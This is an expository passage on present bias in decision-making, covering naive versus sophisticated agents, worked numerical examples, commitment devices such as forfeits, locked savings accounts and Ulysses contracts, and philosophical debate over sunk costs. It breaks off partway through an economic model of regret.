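Even a small present bias can lead to large losses in this way. Suppose β is 0.9 and a task takes 1 unit of effort today and 10 per cent more each day, with a deadline after thirty days. The naive agent compares 1 now with 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 tomorrow, so it waits. It repeats this comparison every day until the deadline, when the task takes 17.4 units. The sophisticated agent does the task on the first day. If a reward grows at the same rate instead, the sophisticated agent takes 1 on the first day, while the naive agent waits until the day before the deadline and gets 15.9.

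A sophisticated agent facing a task with immediate costs never incurs more than 1/β times the lowest cost available. On the lowest-cost day, it waits only if β times the cost it will eventually incur is below that day's cost, and it forecasts the eventual cost correctly. With β = 0.5 and a lowest cost of 3, the limit is 6, and the agent in the film example had a cost of 5. A naive agent can exceed the limit because it forecasts its eventual cost incorrectly.

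Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* that this limit holds for any task that an agent can complete by different sequences of steps, however many there are. A naive agent's costs, by contrast, can grow exponentially with the size of the task. But when agents are collecting rewards, a naive agent always gets at least a fraction β of the best possible total, while a sophisticated one can end up with an exponentially small share.

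Kleinberg and colleagues also considered agents that know they have a present bias but misjudge its size. An agent that underestimates its bias can do as badly as a fully naive one. An agent that overestimates it is much safer. If it believes it treats immediate costs as three times their size but actually treats them as double, its total cost never exceeds three times the minimum. In problems involving costs, an agent unsure of its bias can therefore limit its worst-case cost by assuming a larger bias.

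Most people probably fall between the naive and sophisticated extremes. O'Donoghue and Rabin cite alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs as evidence of sophistication, since a naive person would see no need to restrict herself. But people also keep predicting that tomorrow they will have the willpower they lacked today. Someone may know that she is usually too optimistic about finishing projects and still be too optimistic about the current one.

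### How foresight can change a plan in unexpected ways

A sophisticated agent may overcorrect. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone has to write a paper on Friday night, Saturday or Sunday. The paper will be worth 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 on either of the other days, but she will miss that day's sports broadcast, which is worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. Saturday is best, with a net value of 10. If β = 0.5, however, her Saturday self would put the paper off until Sunday, for a net value of only 5. She foresees this and writes it on Friday, for a net value of 9. An observer who saw only that she started early might think she had the opposite of a present bias.

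She may even choose something that is worse at every date than another option she has. Suppose she must do something once in the next three weeks. Doing it in week 1 brings no reward and a later cost of 1. Week 2 brings an immediate reward of 5 and a later cost of 8, and week 3 brings a reward of 1 and no cost. Week 3 is better than week 1, but if she waits, her week-2 self will act. That self gives later rewards and costs half weight, so she values acting at 5 − ½(8) = 1 and waiting at only ½. To prevent this, she acts in week 1 and accepts the loss of 1. No agent with consistent preferences would do this, so researchers can in principle detect inconsistent preferences without waiting for someone to buy a commitment device.

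Foresight can also help an agent resist immediate rewards. Suppose an agent must use a film coupon in one of three weeks, when the films are worth 6, 11 and 21. A sophisticated agent with β = 0.5 uses it in the first week, because it predicts that it would otherwise use it in the second. If it has two coupons and can use only one a week, skipping the first film forces it to see the other two, which it values at ½(11 + 21) = 16. If it used a coupon immediately, it would use the other in week 2, for a total value of 6 + ½(11) = 11.5. It therefore waits and sees the two best films, while a naive agent sees the two worst.

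Kleinberg and colleagues found that raising a reward can also stop a sophisticated agent from trying to earn it. Suppose an agent with β = 0.5 can pay 6 to enter an essay competition on Monday. Writing the essay takes effort equivalent to 6 on Tuesday or 10 on Wednesday, and every finished essay wins a prize on Thursday.

- If the prize is 19, Wednesday's self would not write the essay, because half of 19 is less than 10. Tuesday's self knows that waiting means losing the prize, so it writes the essay. Monday's self values entering at −6 + ½(19 − 6) = 0.5 and enters.
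- If the prize is 21, Wednesday's self would write the essay, so Tuesday's self leaves it to Wednesday. Monday's self values entering at −6 + ½(21 − 10) = −0.5 and stays out.

The smaller prize works better because it makes Wednesday's self unreliable, so Tuesday's self can't leave the work to it.

### Plans that every self would prefer

In the examples so far, how well an agent does depends on the total of its costs and rewards, with every date weighted equally. O'Donoghue and Rabin defend this long-run view, but a critic can object that it favours an outsider's weights over those of the self that has to act. This objection doesn't apply if all the selves agree that another plan would be better.

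*Commitment and Welfare* (Caliendo and Findley, 2014) shows how this can happen. A tree bears one fruit a day. The agent can eat the fruit immediately, for a value of 1, or let it ripen and eat it the next day, for a value of 2. If β = 0.4, every self values the next day's ripe fruit at only 0.8, so it prefers to eat the fruit now. Each self would like later selves to wait but cannot make them, so in equilibrium the agent always eats unripe fruit.

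If the tree bears only one fruit, the self that finds it does best by eating it. Suppose instead that the tree bears two, one on day 1 and one on day 2. The day-1 self values eating both unripe at 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4, and letting both ripen at 0.4 × (2 + 2) = 1.6. It loses by leaving its own fruit to ripen, but gains more from the day-2 self's patience. The day-2 self is also better off, because it eats a ripe fruit that day and will get another on day 3. The day-3 self gets a fruit instead of nothing. All three selves prefer the patient plan, although the day-1 and day-2 selves would each still eat the unripe fruit if doing so didn't affect what the other selves did.

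When ripe fruit is only a third better than unripe, it takes six days for all the selves to agree. Caliendo and Findley explain that when there are few selves, each has a large influence on the outcome and may get close to what it wants. With many selves, each controls only a small part, and the outcome can be far from what any of them wants. The result depends on each self caring about consumption at other dates, because if each cared only about consumption at its own date, any move away from the equilibrium would hurt at least one of them.

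As in the money pump with two claims, foresight does not help, because one self's restraint would not make the others wait.

### Distrust between selves that share a goal

Selves can fail to cooperate even without a present bias. Charlie and Dean both think of themselves as hard workers, and both stay up too late to work well the next day. Charlie stayed up last night and got little done today, so she would feel guilty about going to bed early. She stays up again and gets little done the next day too. All her selves would benefit from one early night, but none is willing to take it. Dean would be willing to go to bed early, but he doesn't believe that tomorrow's Dean would work hard even after a good night's sleep. If he is right, the early night would be wasted.

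A simple model shows how distrust like Dean's can sustain itself. An agent that lives forever chooses each day between options worth 2, 1 and 0. It discounts exponentially with δ = 0.9, so all its selves rank the possible futures the same way. Suppose that every self chooses 1 as long as all the earlier ones did, but that once any self chooses something else, every later self chooses 0.

A self that keeps to the pattern can expect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while a self that chooses 2 gets 2 and then nothing. Each self therefore does best by choosing 1, even though choosing 2 every day would be worth 20 to each of them. Each self predicts its successors' choices correctly, but because none ever chooses 2, the agent never finds out whether the punishment would follow. The more patient the agent is, the more a self loses by breaking the pattern. With δ below one half, keeping to the pattern would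 be worth less than 2, and the first self would break it.

Most game theorists would reject this solution because the threat is not credible. They require an equilibrium to be *subgame perfect*, meaning that each player's strategy must still be a best response in every situation, including those that should never arise. If some self does choose 2, the next self is supposed to choose 0 and get nothing. But it would do better by choosing 2, even if all its successors then chose 0. It therefore has no reason to carry out the punishment, so the threat should not deter an earlier self that realises this.

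Subgame perfection rules out every outcome here except choosing 2 each day. Let w be the lowest value that the agent's future can have in any situation under a subgame-perfect strategy. Any self can choose 2 today, and the future from tomorrow on will then be worth at least w, so the future from today on must be worth at least 2 + 0.9w. This holds in the worst situation too, so w ≥ 2 + 0.9w, which gives w ≥ 20. Since 20 is also the most the agent can get, every self must choose 2.

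This proof works because all the selves want the same thing. When their preferences conflict, threats between them can be credible and can support a good plan as well as a bad one. Suppose the fruit tree lives for ever and the agent has β = 0.4 and δ = 0.9. Each self lets its fruit ripen as long as all the earlier selves did, but after a single lapse every later self eats unripe fruit. Waiting is then worth 0.4 × 2 × 9 = 7.2 to today's self, compared with 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.6 for eating today's fruit, so it waits. The threat is credible because once the selves stop cooperating, eating unripe fruit is the best each of them can do.

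If the tree has a known last day, this arrangement collapses, as it did with the film coupon. The self that finds the last fruit has no future cooperation to protect, so it eats the fruit unripe, and the previous self knows this. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that a little uncertainty could prevent some of this unravelling, as it does between two people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But each self acts only once, so a later self can learn something new from its restraint only if the agent does not fully know how strong its own bias is. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole later modelled how an agent in that situation can learn to trust itself.

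One can defend the self-distrusting equilibrium by questioning whether subgame perfection describes real agents. An agent that could settle its whole policy at the outset could include threats and carry them out, whereas one that reconsiders whenever someone defies a threat should never punish if doing so leaves it worse off. But people take revenge when it gains them nothing, and they support prisons and schools that punish more harshly than the benefits seem to justify. Someone who abandons her diet for good after one slice of cake is similarly punishing herself. On this view, the threat is credible if the agent distrusts itself so much that it would carry the threat out.

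This defence shows that a pattern of self-distrust could be stable for an agent with that disposition, but it doesn't show that Dean has the disposition. The threat applies to him only if he would respond to one early night by giving up on work for good. If he would get up and work, his distrust is a false belief, and one early night would give him evidence against it. Believing that he is the sort of person who works after a good night's sleep might also be enough to get him to bed, without calculating what his later selves will do.

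## Binding later choices: restrictions, deposits and threats against oneself

An agent that can only predict what its later selves will do has to choose among plans they would carry out anyway. If it can also change the options they will face, it has more plans to choose from. *Precommitment* is an action taken now that removes later options or changes their consequences. A *commitment device* is the arrangement used to do this, such as a locked account or a forfeit.

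In the 16-or-30 example, Monday's self wants to wait for the 30, but Tuesday's self values it at only 15 and takes the 16. Suppose the agent signs an agreement on Monday to forfeit 2 if it takes the 16. Taking the 16 would then leave Tuesday's self with only 14, so it waits for the 30. Any forfeit above 1 has the same effect, and the agent never has to pay it.

### Removing options, raising their price and handing over control

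In Homer's *Odyssey*, the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. Odysseus wants to hear it and still get home, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to add more rope if he begs for release. In *The intimate contest for self-command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) began a list of more ordinary cases with this passage. Some people have had their jaws wired shut to lose weight. In one company's dining room, staff had to phone in their lunch orders at 9.30, soon after breakfast, and could eat only what they had ordered. Like the ropes, these arrangements remove an option before the person is tempted to use it.

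Other devices leave the option open but make it less attractive. Someone who puts her alarm clock across the room can still switch it off, but only by getting out of bed. Schelling (1978), in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, describes smokers who carry no cigarettes of their own, so they have to beg for each one. A delay can also make the option less attractive. Schelling (1984), in *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice*, recommends rules that require notice before a relapse and let the person withdraw the notice. Suppose the agent could collect the 16 only a day after asking for it. Tuesday's self would then value it at 8 instead of 16 and would wait for the 30, so the delay has the same effect as a forfeit of 8 without putting any money at risk.

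An agent can also give another person control, as a dieter does when she lets a friend limit what she eats. Unlike the ropes, which hold Odysseus whatever his reasons for wanting to get free, a friend can tell an emergency from an excuse, but the dieter can also persuade her to give in. Many devices combine these methods. Odysseus needed both the ropes and a crew that would ignore him, and a large enough penalty has the same effect as a ban. Tickets bought in advance are harder to classify because the money is spent whether or not the buyer attends.

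People sometimes pay to have fewer options. Christmas savings accounts, which commit a customer to weekly deposits until November, have sometimes paid less interest than ordinary ones. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) says he would pay extra for a hotel room with the television disconnected, because he knows he would stay up to watch the film. Travellers who expect to want a film normally make sure their room has a television, but Schelling plans to frustrate his later wish rather than satisfy it.

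### Threats against oneself

A forfeit is a threat that an earlier self makes against a later one. Schelling describes a Denver clinic that treated people addicted to cocaine. A patient could write a letter confessing to drug use, leave it with the clinic and agree to random tests. If a test found cocaine, the clinic posted the letter. A doctor might address his letter to the state board that could take away his licence. Some weight-loss programmes have used a milder threat, making a client who misses her target forfeit money to the organisation or political group she most dislikes. The same sum deters her more when it goes to such a group, because she cannot console herself that the money did some good.

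The patients needed the clinic because an agent that has lapsed has little reason to carry out such a threat against itself. The clinic also had to be likely to detect a lapse. If Tuesday's self expects to escape the forfeit three times out of four, the forfeit has to exceed 4 rather than 1.

A threat against oneself can be too large. The agent loses nothing if the threat works but, unlike someone who threatens an opponent, bears the harm if anything goes wrong. A laboratory error, for example, could have ended the Denver doctor's career. Suppose there is a one in twenty chance that the agent will lapse however large the forfeit is. A forfeit of 100 then means an average loss of 5 on Tuesday, or 2.5 by Monday's weights. Monday's self gains only 2 by waiting for the 30 (10 instead of 8), so it would do better without the threat.

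### Commitment against flexibility

A lapse can also be the right choice. Suppose an urgent bill makes the early reward worth 25 on Tuesday instead of 16. Monday's self would then prefer the early reward, because it values 25 on Tuesday at 12.5 and 30 on Wednesday at 10. With a forfeit of 2, Tuesday's self would still take the reward, since it would keep 23. A ban would make it wait. The table shows what each arrangement is worth by Monday's weights, and the last column assumes the bill arrives one time in five.

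| Arrangement | No bill | Urgent bill | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 8 | 12.5 | 8.9 |
| Ban on the early reward | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Forfeit of 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 10.3 |

The forfeit is always at least as good as the ban here, but it is better than no device only if the bill arrives less than two-thirds of the time. A forfeit above 10 would stop the agent from taking even the 25. If the forfeit is only 0.5, Tuesday's self takes the 16 and pays, which Monday's self values at 7.75, and the agent would have done better with no device.

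When the early reward can have more than two values, no single forfeit is ideal. Monday's self wants to take any early reward above 20, while Tuesday's self takes any above 15. A forfeit of 5 would make Tuesday's self choose exactly as Monday's self would like. But the agent would then pay 5 every time it had a good reason to take the early reward, and when the reward was 25, the forfeit would use up the whole gain.

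Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, look for the best restriction a person could put on her own spending. In their model, she divides a sum y between consumption now, c, and later, k. When the time comes, she learns how much she needs to spend now, represented by a number θ, and maximises θU(c) + βW(k), where U and W are the utilities of spending in the two periods. Her earlier self does not know θ and wants to maximise the average of θU(c) + W(k). The two selves agree about how much her needs matter and disagree only about β, the weight the later self puts on W. If an outsider could verify her needs, she could sign a contract that set a different limit for each level of need. Because only the later self knows them, the earlier self has to choose a set of options and let the later self pick from it.

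Suppose she has 100 to divide, U and W are both logarithms, β is 0.5 and θ is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 1.5. Her earlier self would like her to spend 33, 50 or 60 now, depending on her need. Without a limit, she would spend 50, 67 or 75. Her earlier self would never want her to spend more than 60, so it loses nothing by ruling that out. The best limit is lower, at about 56. It leaves her slightly short when her need is greatest, but it reduces her overspending when her need is moderate. When her need is low, the limit has no effect and she spends 50 instead of 33.

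A limit on spending now is the same as a minimum level of saving, and Amador and colleagues show that the best arrangement always includes such a minimum. At the highest levels of spending, the later self would spend more than the earlier self would want, whatever her needs, so flexibility there isn't useful. Below that, the best plan gives her less freedom the more the selves disagree and the less her needs vary. This is one reason for compulsory pension contributions, although a government that imposes them has to choose one minimum for people who differ in their needs and in how tempted they are to spend.

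Unlike minimum-saving rules, forfeits waste money when the agent pays them, which economists call *money burning*. Amador and colleagues found conditions under which the best arrangement burns no money, but they wrongly included every case with only two levels of need. *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) showed that the best contract in such cases can burn money, and can do so when the need is greatest. The forfeit of 2 does this when the urgent bill arrives.

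An agent can sometimes have both full commitment and full flexibility. Bond and Sigurdsson (2018), in *Commitment Contracts*, find that this depends on whether the agent will value extra money less in future when she should spend more today. Suppose a farmer sometimes has to hire extra workers before an unusually large harvest. A contract could let her withdraw more money now if she gives up a large payment after the harvest. She will hardly miss the payment if the crop is large, but she would miss it badly in an ordinary year, so temptation alone is less likely to make her accept the exchange. An urgent bill does not reduce her need for money later, so in that case this method could not separate real need from temptation.

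### Who enforces the penalty

Suppose the agent's forfeit of 2 would go to a friend. On Tuesday the agent offers her 0.5 to cancel the agreement. If she refuses, the agent will wait for the 30 and she will get nothing, so she accepts. The agent takes the 16 and keeps 15.5 after paying her, which on Tuesday it prefers to waiting. By Monday's weights, this is worth 7.75, less than the 8 it would have had without any agreement. A sophisticated agent would foresee the bargain and choose a different enforcer.

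The friend is a poor enforcer because she gains by letting the agent off. The agent could name a charity as the recipient, so that she has no claim to sell, but she might still relent out of kindness. Adding a second agreement that punishes cancelling the first doesn't solve the problem, since the people who signed it could cancel it too.

Carrillo and Dewatripont (2001), in *Promises, Promises…*, argue that involving another person helps even if she is willing to renegotiate, because the two have to find a time to meet, whereas someone can abandon a private resolution at any moment. In their model, a producer agrees to pay a monitor if she catches him shirking. Both are present-biased, and they fix their meeting dates in advance. The monitor can check the work only at a meeting, but each meeting also gives them a chance to cancel the agreement. The producer can shirk safely if they never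 meet, but constant meetings would let them renegotiate and remove the threat. The best schedule is somewhere in between and solves only part of the producer's self-control problem.

Banks face the same temptation as the friend, because they can profit by offering a customer a new loan or an early withdrawal when she most wants it. In *Threats to Commitment* (Basu and Conning, 2021), even customers who foresee this cannot get the contract they want. They settle for one that lets their later selves borrow somewhat too much or save somewhat too little, because a stricter contract would lead to a more harmful renegotiation. The customer plans the extra borrowing as a concession, though an observer might take it for a failure of self-control.

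### Trials of savings accounts, deposits and deadlines

Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested a locked savings account with a bank in the Philippines. The account paid no extra interest, and clients could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Of the clients offered the account, 28 per cent opened one, and the offer raised average savings by 81 per cent. But half of those who opened an account never made a second deposit. Only six of the 62 clients who had chosen an amount reached it within a year, and the others' savings stayed locked.

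Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers, also in the Philippines, an account whose contents they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11 per cent accepted. The offer increased the proportion of smokers who quit by 3 percentage points, which is substantial given how few accepted. But two-thirds of those who accepted failed the test, and they lost an average of 277 pesos.

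Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch let students set their own binding deadlines for essays, with lower grades for late work. Choosing the last day of term for every essay would have left the students the most freedom, but about 70 per cent of them chose at least one earlier deadline. In a second study, people paid to proofread texts found more errors with deadlines they had set themselves than with a single final deadline, but they found the most when the experimenters imposed evenly spaced deadlines.

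John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, compared two kinds of savings account among 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines. Everyone first drew up a savings plan for a coming expense, such as school fees, and received an ordinary account with 100 pesos in it. John then offered a randomly chosen half of them an instalment account. Anyone who accepted committed to fixed deposits every week or two and chose the penalty for defaulting, which went to charity. She offered another quarter a locked account of the kind Ashraf and colleagues had tested, and the rest got no further offer.

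By their goal dates, on average 130 days later, the people John had offered the instalment account had saved 429 pesos more than the control group, which saved 27 pesos on average. Those offered the locked account had saved 148 pesos more than the control group. This fits the result of Amador and colleagues, since the instalment account required a minimum level of saving in each period, while the locked account required no saving beyond the opening balance.

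The gains went mainly to the people who completed their plans. Of those who took the instalment account, 55 per cent defaulted and paid 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. The table compares these results with those of two other trials that John reviews. In one, gym members staked money on a pledge never to go 14 days without a visit, and in the other, people bet on their own weight loss.

| Device | Accepted the offer | Followed through, among those who accepted | Cost of failing |
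|---|---|---|---|
| Ashraf and colleagues' locked account | 28% | 50% made a second deposit | Savings locked up |
| John's locked account | 42% | 21% made a second deposit | Savings locked up |
| John's instalment account | 27% | 45% completed the plan | 150–300 pesos |
| Nicotine test | 11% | 34% passed | Savings lost |
| Gym pledge | 12% | 63% kept it | $58 on average |
| Weight-loss bets | Only bettors studied | 20% won | $143 on average |

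A device does not always harm people who miss their goal, because a smoker who fails the test may still have cut down. In John's trial, this applies to few defaulters. More than half of them stopped straight after opening the account, so they paid the penalty and saved almost nothing. Bad luck, such as illness or lost income, is also a poor explanation, because it should have made people drop out at various points, but nearly everyone either stopped at the beginning or completed the plan.

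John thinks that many clients chose penalties too small to change what they would do. Even a small mistake about oneself can cause this. Suppose the agent in the 16-or-30 example believes that Tuesday's self will value the 30 at 15.6, when the true figure is 15. It signs up for a forfeit of 0.5, then takes the 16 and pays. A fully naive agent would not have signed, and a fully sophisticated one would have chosen a forfeit above 1. The agents most at risk are those who know they have a self-control problem but underestimate it.

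John's data fit this account. She measured sophistication by combining a test of inconsistent choices with questions about how tempted people felt. Among equally inconsistent people, the more sophisticated were less likely to open an instalment account, and those who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less. The measure is indirect, and John also considers whether clients were too optimistic about their incomes or simply gave in to the person selling the account. In either case, they would still have chosen a contract that was bad for them.

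A trial at a data-entry firm in Mysore, India, had better results. Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan let workers set a daily target that would halve their piece-rate pay if they missed it. A worker who set no target earned the normal rate whatever she produced, so a target could only cost her money. Workers set one on 36 per cent of the days they attended. *Temptation and Self Control* (Dean 2022) reports that the option raised average output by about 2 per cent. John attributes the high rate of success to large penalties and cautious targets. The workers also chose repeatedly, so they could learn from a bad decision, whereas John's clients had to set a penalty for a product they had never used.

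### Whether people who accept a device need it

The trials seem to show that many people know about their present bias and want protection from it. Mariana Carrera and colleagues questioned this in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022). They offered gym members contracts that penalised them for going too rarely and separate contracts that penalised them for going too often. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. It is hard to see how one person could need both, so some were probably confused about the offers or reluctant to turn an experimenter down. Demand for the contracts fell when the researchers gave people information that made them more aware of their own inconsistency.

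In a more recent experiment, reported in *The Conceptual Foundations of Self-Control and its Link to Impulsivity and Attention* (Cobb-Clark, Silva-Goncalves and colleagues, 2026), 443 adults did a tedious task online in four weekly sessions. Here too, the people who wanted to restrict their own choices were no more present-biased than the others, whether the researchers measured the bias with money or effort. People who rated their self-control highly were more likely to want restrictions. In Kaur and colleagues' trial, by contrast, the workers whose output rose most as payday approached were also the most likely to set targets, as one would expect if present bias drove both.

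People may want to remove a temptation for reasons unrelated to present bias. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a model in which resisting temptation is unpleasant, so a dieter who is sure she will choose the apple may still prefer a menu without the brownie. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, tested this by paying people to watch for changing numbers on a screen while they had the option of giving up some of their earnings to read another participant's strange personal story. Between 23 and 36 per cent preferred not to have access to the story even though they expected to resist it. Only 2.5 per cent fit the standard model, in which people restrict their choices because they expect to give in. When Toussaert gave some of the people who expected to resist access to the story anyway, all but one resisted it.

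If resisting is unpleasant, bans have an advantage over forfeits. A forfeit gives the dieter a stronger reason to resist the brownie, but she still has to resist it. Success rates would also understate the value of a ban, because it helps even people who would have resisted anyway. However, the story was a mild temptation, and people who expect to resist gossip for an hour may not expect to resist cigarettes for six months.

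Mark Dean observes that behavioural economists created most formal commitment devices and that few people use them. Naivety about one's future self-control could explain this, but so could a wish for flexibility. He and a colleague paid 124 people to do sums and offered them contracts with different targets. Thirty-five per cent preferred a contract that let them choose between a low and a high target later, and only 6 per cent preferred to give up one of the targets in advance. Those who wanted the choice tended to use it, so they were not just reluctant to decide. People may not face the same temptation when doing sums as when spending, but the result fits the theory that people avoid binding themselves when they do not know what they will want.

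Two studies published in 2025 found that looser devices can work better than strict ones. Dean Karlan and Leigh Linden compared two accounts that schoolchildren in Uganda could use to save for school expenses. Savings in one could be spent only on education, while the other paid out cash that the children were meant to spend on education. The children saved more in the cash account. In Malawi, Laura Derksen and colleagues found that giving men an appointment made them more likely to get an HIV test, while many of those who staked money on getting tested lost it. Missing an appointment carries little penalty, so an appointment does less harm to someone who wrongly expects to follow through.

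### Ulysses contracts

In these trials, people who had changed their minds could pay the penalty or wait for the account to unlock. A *Ulysses contract*, named after Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin), goes further. In psychiatry, a patient who is well uses one to authorise her doctors to treat her during a later episode of illness even if she refuses. For example, someone with schizophrenia may know that she tends to stop taking her medication when she feels better and then relapses. If she gives her doctors this control, they may later have to use force against her while she tells them to stop.

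Schelling discusses a similar case from an early film of *Moby Dick*. Three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to close the wound. Ahab begs them not to. He understands what will happen and why, so they cannot excuse themselves by saying he is confused. Schelling thinks nobody doubts they were right. When the story resumes, Ahab shows no regret and bears them no grudge.

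The case for Ulysses contracts is similar. Before an episode, the patient wants to be treated during it, and afterwards she is glad she was. She objects only during the episode, which is short but has consequences she will live with for years. If her doctors respect her refusal, they let one temporary self overrule all the others. She also stated her wishes in advance in the contract, whereas Ahab's sailors had to guess his.

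The selves who endorse the contract differ from those who undergo the treatment, though. As a boy, Schelling slept with one blanket too few to toughen himself for Antarctic exploration. Each evening a warm boy removed the blanket, and each night a cold boy, who never got to make the decision, woke up and cursed him. Schelling warns that people who write about self-control have the same bias. He writes only when awake, so "the self that might prefer bed goes unrepresented". A patient who is well may likewise have forgotten how bad the side effects were, and she may be grateful afterwards partly because they are over.

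A refusal may also reflect new information, like the urgent bill that made the 16 worth 25. The patient may have developed a reaction to the drug that she could not have foreseen when she signed. A contract that required treatment whatever she said would be as rigid as a ban. A contract can leave more room for such reasons if she specifies which drugs she accepts and which signs of illness should bring it into force, and if someone other than the treating doctor checks that the signs are present.

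These contracts would make the most difference early in a relapse, when treatment might prevent the worst of the episode but the patient may still be competent. Overriding her is hardest to justify then, because a competent patient can normally refuse treatment for any reason, including a bad one. Lawyers usually think of the contracts as setting the earlier wishes of a competent person against the later wishes of someone who has lost her legal competence, but doctors can often treat an incompetent patient without a contract.

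If a person's successive selves are like different people, as Hedden holds, signing the contract gives the earlier self no special authority over the later one. A defender of the contract would then have to argue from the patient's interests or from the harm she might do to others. Someone who thinks a person can bind herself can also argue that the patient did so by signing, but has to explain why the later self cannot release the doctors. Schelling raises this problem about anyone who promises to frustrate a friend later and then hears the friend cancel the promise. The person who receives a promise can ordinarily cancel it, but this kind of promise would be useless if the friend could.

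The contract is easiest to defend when the illness comes and goes, because the self that signed it will return and can revise it in light of what happened. Parfit's nobleman, who expects his politics to shift permanently from left to right, could also ask his friends to hold him to his youthful views, but no later self would be glad that they did.

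## Prepaid tickets and the wish not to waste money

People can also put pressure on their later selves by paying for something early, without a contract or an enforcer. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), the philosopher Robert Nozick describes someone who wants to go to many concerts but knows she will often feel too tired on the night. She buys all her tickets in advance rather than at the door, because she hates wasting money and expects that not wanting to waste the tickets will get her out of the house.

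### How a ticket differs from a forfeit

Suppose going to a concert takes an effort of 12 on the night and brings a benefit of 20 afterwards. If the concert is free and the concert-goer has β = 0.5, she values going at ½(20 − 12) = 4 a week ahead. On the night she values it at −12 + ½(20) = −2, so she stays in. A forfeit of 3 for staying in would change her mind, but a ticket she bought for 3 the week before might not, because that money is gone whether or not she goes. The table shows how she values her options on the night, counting anything she has already paid.

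| Arrangement | Staying in | Going | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free concert | 0 | −2 | Stays in |
| Free concert, forfeit of 3 | −3 | −2 | Goes |
| Ticket for 3 at the door | 0 | −5 | Stays in |
| Ticket for 3 bought earlier, waste doesn't bother her | −3 | −5 | Stays in |
| Ticket for 3 bought earlier, waste bothers her by 2.5 | −5.5 | −5 | Goes |

The early ticket makes her go only if leaving it unused bothers her by more than 2, which requires her to give weight to a sunk cost.

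In one case, paying early helps even if she doesn't care about waste, because it takes the price out of the later decision. If the effort were 8, going would be worth 2 to her on the night, not counting the price of the ticket. She would stay at home if she had to pay 3 at the door, but she would go if she already had a ticket. Paying early would not help if she could sell the ticket for 3 on the night, since going would then mean giving up that money.

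### Whether money already spent is a reason to go

Economics textbooks treat it as a mistake to give weight to sunk costs. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, explain why with a story about a man who wins a free ticket to a football game and persuades a friend to buy one for $12. When a blizzard begins, the winner decides to stay at home, but his friend wants to go because he doesn't want to waste the $12. The friend has lost that money whether he goes or not, so it can't count in favour of either option. If the discomfort of three hours in the snow would outweigh the enjoyment of the game, both men should stay at home.

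Nozick defends the tendency as useful because it helps the concert-goer do what she judged best when she wasn't tired. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2022) adds that it can help her convince other people that she will turn up. A friend who knows how much she hates waste has more reason to believe her once she has bought a ticket.

Steele's (1996) main criticism of this argument, as Doody explains in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, is that it gives a person a reason to have the tendency but no reason to act on it. On the night, going is no better just because her dislike of waste has been useful. Steele also distinguished giving weight to past spending from wanting to finish what one has started. Someone who goes to a concert because she planned to may not be thinking about the money.

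Steele's main objection works against the claim that Nozick has shown that going is rational on the night. It is weaker against buying the ticket early, because the concert-goer can regard her dislike of waste as a weakness and still use it, just as she might put her alarm clock across the room because she knows she is lazy.

Doody goes further and defends the choice to go, even when it is made on the night. He imagines someone who paid $100 for an opera ticket and now feels like staying in. If she had found the ticket, she would simply stay in. Because she paid for it, staying in would reveal that she had changed her mind or guessed wrongly about what she would want. Doody calls this *diachronic misfortune*, meaning that her choices have led to an outcome she considers worse than one she could have reached by choosing differently. If she goes, she can hide it, as the game show contestant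 could have done. Doody thinks it is reasonable to want a flattering story about oneself, so going can be reasonable too, unless something else matters more.

He supports this with cases in which people lose money but feel no pull to use what they got for it. In one, a ticket clerk gives a customer an opera ticket instead of a $100 note in his change. The customer never chose to buy the ticket, so staying home reveals nothing about his judgment. In another, a woman rents an expensive raincoat for a camping trip and the weather stays dry. Wearing the raincoat would not hide the wasted money, because everyone can see that it isn't raining.

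A wish to stick to plans explains these reactions less well. Doody points out that a person may buy an opera ticket only to have the option of going, and still feel that she ought to use it. She would not be breaking a plan by staying home.

One can object that the ticket-holder is then responding to her wish to look good, and that the money she spent only prompts that wish. Similarly, everyone would use their tickets if unused ones exploded, but not because of what they had paid. Doody accepts part of this objection. He doubts that anyone honours sunk costs if that means caring about past spending purely for its own sake, but he thinks doing so is often reasonable if the phrase covers the ordinary cases. He agrees with the textbooks about people whose main aim is to make money.

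If Doody is right, the concert-goer's ticket should make her more likely to go when she is in a passing mood, but leave her free to stay home in an emergency. Nobody can see her tiredness, so she can hide it by going, while a severe blizzard would give her an obvious excuse. But Doody also suggests that the wish to hide mistakes works best when people are unaware of it, and the concert-goer is planning around hers. Her plan may still work, because Arkes and Blumer found the sunk cost effect no weaker among students who had taken economics courses, so knowing the argument against sunk costs does not seem to stop people from being influenced by them.

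### A family in a snowstorm

In a story by Richard Thaler, a family pays $40 for tickets to a basketball game 60 miles away and drives there through a snowstorm, although they would have stayed home if the tickets had been a gift. In *Rationalizing the Past*, the economist Eyster (2002) explains this by supposing that people want their past choices to look right and will adjust their current choices accordingly.

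In his version, the tickets cost 40, the game is worth 80, and getting there costs 100 in the snow and nothing otherwise. The family's regret is how much more it could have had by choosing differently earlier, given what it does now. The family multiplies this regret by a weight, r, and subtracts the result from its actual payoff.

- If the family stays at home, its payoff is −40. It could have stayed at home without buying tickets and had 0, so its regret is 40 and the total is −40 − 40r.
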